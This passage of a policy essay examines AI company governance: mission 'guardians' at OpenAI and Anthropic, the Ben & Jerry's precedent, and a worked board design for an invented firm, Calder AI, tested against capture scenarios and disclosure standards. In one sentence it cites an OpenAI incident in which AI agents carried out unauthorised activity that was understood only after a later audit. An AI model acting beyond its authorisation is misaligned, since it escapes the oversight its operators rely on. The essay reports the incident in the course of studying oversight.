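Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Harvard doctoral candidate Idan Reiter compare this history with OpenAI and Anthropic in their 2026 paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They use "guardians" for people who can override investors for the sake of a mission. As Gioino explains, the risk is that guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended.

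The Ben & Jerry's board tried to end sales in the occupied territories, but its attempt led Unilever to give up any control over those sales. At OpenAI, most of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman lost their own seats, and several safety researchers later left. Fried thinks the directors' attempt to make OpenAI safer probably made it less safe. He also doubts that the 2025 restructuring solved the problem, because OpenAI's foundation still has powers that investors can't easily take away. If these powers make it hard to sell shares to the public, he expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to relax the terms they negotiated.

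Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because a supermajority of investors can end the trust and remove its directors. Fried calls this a "kill switch" and expects that investors will hardly ever use it, because trustees who want to keep their positions will back off when investors strongly object. The trust also elects only a majority of the board, and some board decisions need more than a majority.

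The paper makes a good case that a legal right to overrule investors doesn't guarantee the ability to do it. Its evidence on costs is weaker. Gioino reports that Unilever lost between $20 billion and $26 billion in market value in the months after the 2021 announcement, and that its shares fell 8 percent in the first week. But Unilever also warned investors about rising costs that week, and its shares fell sharply six months later when its bid for a large consumer healthcare business became public. Ben & Jerry's accounted for only about 2 percent of Unilever's sales, so the boycott probably explains a fairly small part of the loss.

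Three companies are also too few to show how guardians usually behave. Fried and Reiter say that no others have given guardians this kind of power over investors. That claim depends on a narrow definition, because the trustees at Thomson Reuters have held a blocking share since 1984. The trustees have had no similar crisis, but they have also avoided major fights with the owners, most obviously in 2007, when they allowed the Thomson takeover. Guardians may therefore last longest when they rarely oppose the owners.

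The difficulty with Fried's praise for the kill switch is that trustees who back off whenever investors strongly object will be of little use when a company wants to release a dangerous but very profitable model, because that is when investors will object most. Such trustees can still improve many small decisions. Fried also wrote the paper before the public knew the listing's final terms. If the founders' share counts towards the supermajority, investors can't use the switch without the founders, who may be the people the trustees most need to restrain.

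### The case for and against an escape clause

The arrangement still needs a way to overrule the trustees. Calder's arbitrator can remove a trustee for hiding a conflict of interest or leaking secrets, but not for poor judgment. Nine honest trustees could elect directors who neglect security, or could become so cautious that the best researchers leave for a less careful competitor. If they also influenced the choice of their successors, nobody could correct them.

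An owner with no lawful way to end the arrangement may also look for a worse way around it. Unilever couldn't dismiss the Ben & Jerry's directors, so it sold the business they were arguing about. An AI company in the same position could move its models to a new subsidiary or license them to another firm. A clause that lets owners end the arrangement slowly and publicly may protect the trustees better than a complete ban on ending it.

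The strongest argument against such a clause is that the people the trustees oversee can use it. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion, so a decision that lowered the price by 10 percent would cost stockholders about $150 billion. They could spend a great deal on a campaign against the trustees and still come out ahead. The trustees, who own no shares, would have little reason beyond conscience to endure such a campaign.

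Much of this conflict disappears if the clause lets stockholders replace the trustees but not abolish the trust. Calder's nominating commission and random panel would choose the new trustees in the usual way. Stockholders who thought the trustees incompetent would get new ones, while those who wanted no oversight would gain much less, because the new trustees might make the same decision. Anthropic's failsafe, as Fried describes it, goes further by letting investors end the trust.

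### Thresholds, delays and public notice

A high voting threshold for an override is the most common safeguard, but whose votes count matters more than the percentage. At Calder, the founder already holds most of the votes needed to reach an 80 percent threshold. It would be better to require two-thirds of the votes held by people other than the founder, executives and their relatives. The founder could then campaign for an override but not vote for it. The rule should count only votes cast, with a minimum turnout of perhaps half, so that small investors who ignore the ballot don't make an override impossible.

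This still leaves the decision to investors, who may all want the same profitable release. Calder could also require an outside body to agree. The nominating commission is a reasonable choice, since its members have no stake in the company, while the investors have $150 billion at stake. The commission would have to confirm only that the complaint was about the trustees' general competence and was not a response to one unpopular decision, though it might get this wrong.

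Delay protects against decisions made in anger or under pressure. OpenAI's board fell within five days. If Calder required two votes at least a year apart to pass an amendment, the trustees would have time to explain themselves, and a safety concern that seemed exaggerated at first might turn out to be justified. A delay doesn't help against employees who threaten to resign immediately, because they can make the trustees' position impossible without an amendment.

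If the trustees really are bad, the delay also keeps them in place for another year. They could use that time to change the rules in their own favour, so Calder should freeze all changes to the trust agreement between the two votes. The trustees should keep their other powers. If they lost the right to replace directors as soon as someone called a vote, investors could stop them from using it just by calling one.

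Public notice is the least burdensome safeguard. A listed company must send out a proxy statement before a stockholder vote, so an attempt to override Anthropic's trust this way would become public beforehand. The trustees and the company could more easily hide a change they agreed between themselves because, as loops notes, the trust doesn't have to make public filings of its own. Calder's trust agreement should make any amendment invalid until 60 days after the company has published the full text, the reasons for it and the name of whoever proposed it.

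Advance notice should also cover transactions that could make the trust irrelevant. Under the charter loops examined, Anthropic had to tell its trustees before it transferred a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares changed hands. Notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors, but it helps only if those directors are willing to vote against the deal. Calder could block the easiest way to bypass the trustees by requiring their consent before its best models are moved out of the company.

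None of these limits is certain to survive a financial collapse. Lenders rescuing a company may insist on new directors, as MPower's did, and a business that can't pay its staff next month can't wait out a year's delay. If Calder went bankrupt, a court could approve a plan that cancelled its existing shares, including the trustees' special share. The trustees therefore have a reason to watch the company's borrowing as closely as its models. If a loan would give the lender the right to choose directors, the charter should let the trustees see it before Calder signs.

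## A complete design worked through and tested

Calder AI's charter has grown one rule at a time. To see how the rules work together, suppose Calder adopts a board of eleven directors. Investors and the founder choose four, employees elect three, and the other four are public-interest members. This split is an example, not a recommendation. A designer who cared most about public control would want more than four public-interest seats, though a founder might refuse to give them.

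### Choosing the four public-interest directors

**Selection.** Five members of Calder's seven-member nominating commission must agree on a shortlist of six, and a randomly selected panel of 25 picks the winner, so the experts who screen candidates don't have the final say. The six institutions each name one commissioner for three years, and two of these terms end each year. The seventh commissioner, the retired judge, needs the votes of five of the other six to be appointed. A trust company holds one special share and must vote it for the panel's choice. Calder rejected letting members choose their own successors because three friends could keep the seats among themselves.

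**Eligibility.** Calder keeps its limits on political office, company ties and AI shares, including the five-year wait for former officials and employees. It rejected a lifetime bar on former officials because that would exclude people like Ben Bernanke. At most one of the four may be a former official, and one seat is for a technical safety researcher. Outsiders can check nearly all of these requirements from public records.

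**Terms.** Each member serves a single six-year term, because someone who can't be reappointed has less reason to please the people who make appointments. One seat opens every 18 months. Members can be removed only if an outside arbitrator finds serious misconduct. The rejected alternative, Anthropic's renewable one-year term, lets colleagues quietly drop a critic.

**Amendment.** A change to these rules needs the board's approval, two stockholder votes at least a year apart, and the consent of five commissioners. In each vote, the change must win an ordinary majority of all votes and two-thirds of those cast by people other than the founder, executives and their relatives. This prevents the people who would gain from a change from making it alone. Calder rejected a simple 80 percent threshold because the founder's 55 percent would supply most of it.

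### How much power each group has

Ordinary decisions, including hiring and dismissing the chief executive, need a majority of the directors in office, which is six votes when every seat is full. The investors' bloc and the public-interest bloc have eight votes together, and either of them has seven with the employees. Any two blocs can therefore win a vote, but none can win alone. Each bloc has a third of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index, even though the employees have one fewer seat than each of the others.

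Calder requires eight votes for grave decisions: changing the charter, selling the company, moving its best models elsewhere, or releasing a model that it rated dangerous in its own tests. Investors and public-interest directors together have exactly eight votes, so they don't need the employees. Employees and either of the other blocs would be one vote short. Employees therefore have no power over the decisions they may know most about, and the other two blocs each have half.

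Calder can fix this by also requiring the consent of two of the three employee directors. All three blocs then have to agree, so each has a third of the power again. The drawback is that employees also gain a veto, which they could use to block a sale of the company that everyone else wanted. They could not use it to force a release, since a model stays unreleased unless all three blocs approve it.

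Changing the number of votes required would be simpler but has drawbacks. If seven votes were enough, any two blocs could win again, so investors and employees could release a dangerous model even if all four public-interest directors objected. If nine were required, all three blocs would be necessary, but management would need to persuade only one employee director if it already had the other eight votes.

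If investors and employees vote together for a release, they have seven votes, and one public-interest director who sides with them against the other three gives them the eighth. A designer most worried about this could also require three of the four public-interest directors to consent.

Empty seats also change the balance. The table shows each bloc's power over ordinary decisions as public-interest seats fall vacant.

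| Empty public-interest seats | Directors (investor, employee, public) | Votes needed | Investor power | Employee power | Public-interest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 3, 4 | 6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 4, 3, 3 | 6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 1 | 5 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 0 | 4 | All | 0 | 0 |

Power remains equal when two public-interest seats are vacant. When three are vacant, the employees and the last public-interest director have only four of the eight votes, so nothing can pass without the investors and the founder, who together hold two-thirds of the power. When all four are vacant, the investors and the founder control every ordinary decision.

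Calder counts only sitting directors because a fixed requirement of six votes would give investors two-thirds of the power after only two public-interest vacancies. The employees and the two remaining public-interest directors would then have only five votes between them. A fixed requirement would work better if all four public-interest seats were empty, since investors would still need the employees' support, but two vacancies are much more likely than four.

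Grave decisions need eight votes even when board seats are empty. If all four public-interest seats are empty, only seven directors remain, so no grave decision can pass. Emptying those seats would therefore not help someone who wanted to release a dangerous model, but it would help someone who wanted to choose the chief executive.

### A president demands a say in appointments

Suppose the president asks Calder to give a public-interest seat to a former aide and hints that federal contracts depend on it. Calder's chief executive can truthfully reply that the company has no power to fill the seat. The trust company may vote the special share only for the panel's choice, and a recent aide is ineligible anyway. This protection lasts as long as the charter does, unless Congress overrides it.

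But these rules cover only the four public-interest seats. The founder could offer the aide one of the investors' seats, which would give the president a friendly director. Calder should therefore apply its bars on political office, including the five-year wait, to all eleven seats.

A president can also pressure the company without mentioning the board. Tsiphorah Fried recounts in *Who Governs the Machine?* that the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions in July 2025, when Claude became the first frontier model authorised for classified networks. Early the next year, the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use for any lawful military purpose. In June 2026, Washington temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models. However they were appointed, Calder's directors would have to decide how much lost business they could bear.

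Calder's charter requires the company and the commission to publish, within 30 days, any official's request about a seat, so outsiders would see a formal demand. If an official called the founder privately instead, outsiders would probably see only an appointment that was hard to explain.

### The founder tries to replace the selectors

The founder can't rewrite the commission's rules without its consent, so the practical way to capture the commission is through the institutions that name commissioners. Large gifts to a few of them might help. Two commissioners change each year, so getting five friendly ones appointed would take between two and three years.

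The founder then needs only two friendly public-interest directors, because the investors' bloc already has four votes and two more would give it six. Those two seats come up for appointment between 18 months and three years after the commission begins to favor the founder. The plan takes three and a half to six years in total, assuming that nobody resigns early and that the panel accepts the commission's shortlists.

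The design is much weaker when the employees already support the founder. One friendly public-interest director then provides the eighth vote for a grave decision, and that seat comes up for appointment within 18 months of the commission's capture.

Outsiders would have several years of evidence. Calder has to publish the name of each new commissioner, every shortlist, and its own donations to the six institutions. Donations from the founder's personal foundation would be easier to miss, so the disclosure rule should cover those too.

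### Staff threaten to leave

Calder's seven investor and employee directors vote to release a dangerous model, and the four public-interest directors refuse. Three-quarters of the staff then sign a letter saying they will join a competitor unless the four resign.

The bar on removing members for their votes protects the four for the rest of their terms. If they stand firm, the model stays unreleased. But no charter can make engineers come to work, and the four may give in within days, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. *AI Alignment Is a Governance Problem* says the safeguards in OpenAI's later restructuring "exist on paper", and so would Calder's until a crisis tested them.

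Even if four directors resigned together, the remaining seven couldn't release the model, because release takes eight votes. But they could replace a cautious chief executive by four votes to three. The panel's sealed list of runners-up lasts two years, so it could quickly refill only one or two of the four seats. The usual selectors would have 90 days to fill the others before a default authority stepped in. Calder might have about three months for tempers to cool, though its best researchers could leave in that time.

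The letter would almost certainly become public. To find out what employees actually think, Calder should have the outside firm that runs its staff elections hold a secret ballot and publish the totals within a week. The four should publish their reasons too, leaving out anything that would help someone misuse the model.

### Investors try to amend the charter

Suppose several large funds want to abolish the public-interest seats. They first need the votes of eight directors, including two elected by employees. If those two agree, one public-interest director could still provide the deciding vote.

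The stockholders vote next. The founder holds 55 percent, so the other investors can't reach an ordinary majority alone. The founder also needs their support, because a separate test requires two-thirds of the votes they cast. If they all vote, that means 30 of their 45 percentage points. At the minimum turnout of half, it means only 15, which a few funds might hold between them.

If the founder and the funds agree, the strongest protection is the commission's power to refuse its consent. An amendment takes at least 14 months, because it requires 60 days' notice and a year between votes, so anyone who reads Calder's proxy statements would know about it in advance.

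Companies that can't change the charter may apply pressure through contracts instead. Zinner lists seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, that bought Anthropic shares privately when it listed. Their new shares carry no general vote, but Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over when it can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due in the twelve months after September 2026. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them this way.

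The commission sees any financing that affects board seats before Calder signs it, but in a real emergency the commission would have very little time to object.

### The public-interest members become a closed circle

Calder's public-interest directors can't choose their successors or serve again, which removes the usual way for a board to become a closed circle. Calder also rejects anyone who has worked with two or more sitting members in the past ten years. But if the commissioners all know the same people, the shortlist can still come from one circle.

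The random panel gives only limited protection against one circle taking all four seats. If three of the six people on every shortlist come from that circle, and the panel takes no account of this, the chance of it happening is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If five of the six do, the chance is (5/6)⁴, or about 48 percent. The panel can reject a whole shortlist, but only if someone tells its members what the candidates have in common.

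Replacing all four directors takes between four and a half and six years, so a circle would form slowly. Calder publishes each shortlisted candidate's employers, main funders and past work with commissioners, so an outsider could see one forming after two or three rounds. But these disclosures don't show friendships or shared assumptions about AI.

### Judging a company by what it publishes

A designer can make an invented company as open as necessary. People who want to judge a real board depend on what the company discloses. In October 2026, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, proposed three questions that every AI company should answer in public:

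1. Who inside the company can stop a decision, and who answers for approving it?
2. Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI systems build new ones faster than people can check them?

The paper sets a standard for the answers so that a company can't just describe its good intentions. Each answer should name a person, say when the arrangement began or will begin, and include a number that someone else can measure. It should also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that this has never happened. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge tells outsiders more than the number of stops, and they don't treat more stops as better.

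They want companies to start with disclosures that don't require a competitor's agreement. A "governance map" would show who holds each power, who can override that person, and who must hear about an override. A decision register would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, whether anyone could still undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. The public would get a summary, and objectors' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could speak up.

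Each company would also publish how long it took to build a new system and how long independent reviewers took to check it. A long review isn't necessarily a good one, and there is no natural limit to the gap between the two times. The concern is "review debt", which builds up when a company starts its next system before resolving problems with the last. The paper therefore asks companies to say in advance which checks they must finish before taking the next step. It cites an incident at OpenAI in which engineers saw some unauthorised activity by AI agents in May 2026 but understood its significance only after an audit in July.

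In later steps, a contract would let an outside supervisor stop certain actions, such as a very large training run, and eventually a law would make supervision compulsory. The paper also suggests an independent body to judge companies' answers, with five to seven members serving three-year terms and no seat for any company or fund under judgment. A majority of the other members could remove a member, but the paper doesn't specify who appoints them. On a five-person body, three members could dismiss a critic, so the body would need the same protections against a closed circle as Calder.

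The standard is also a poor fit for some good arrangements. Calder's random panel votes in secret and then disbands, so no named person is accountable for its choice. Calder could instead name the commission's chair as the person accountable for the shortlist and the process.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that neither governance theory nor their fifty historical examples prove that the measures would work. Three of the four also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The group expects hospitals, banks and other customers to favour companies that answer the questions, provided that buyers and investors ask them. But *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of AI risk reporting by the world's largest companies, concludes that companies gain little credit for disclosing AI risks and may attract criticism.

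The need for secrecy is a weaker excuse for publishing nothing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that companies can publish summaries of their governance and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted reviewers. It notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on companies to disclose information about their internal governance.

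An outsider can partly map Anthropic's governance from its filings. According to Popular AI, the registration statement says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee therefore can't stop a release, so the map has to trace that power through the directors the trust elects. The filings are less helpful on whether those directors have ever stopped anything.

### Questions for an existing board

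Published ratings offer a quick comparison of companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and cited governance among its strengths, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. But a grade doesn't show who can dismiss a trustee or what happens when a seat is empty. The five tests suggest more specific questions, the last of which comes from *Who Can Say No?*

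| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Can an official fill, block or empty any seat, including the investors' seats? | Charter, selectors' rules, agreements with government |
| Who chooses the selectors, and how soon could new ones fill enough seats to change a vote? | Trust agreement or commission rules, members' start and end dates |
| Which decisions need more than a majority, and do empty seats count? | Charter, bylaws, current list of directors |
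| What can employees approve or block, and is their ballot secret? | Terms of employee shares, election rules, exit agreements |
| Who can change each rule, and do the founders' votes count? | Charter, trust agreement, stockholders' agreements, major loans and supply contracts |
| What ties do the members have to one another, to the selectors and to the company's investors? | Conflict-of-interest disclosures, shortlists, employers' lists of donors |
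| Has anyone used the power to refuse, and did the refusal last? | Decision register, board minutes, court records |

These documents need to be read together. AI Lab Watch studied an earlier version of Anthropic's charter and read one clause as letting the trust's special stock exist forever unless the trust itself decided otherwise, a reading it said "seems crazy". Settling the matter also required the trust agreement, which has since become public.

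Board minutes and candidate shortlists normally stay private. If a company won't publish them, it could at least state how many candidates its selectors have rejected, how many of its proposals the public-interest members have changed, and whether they have ever stopped one.
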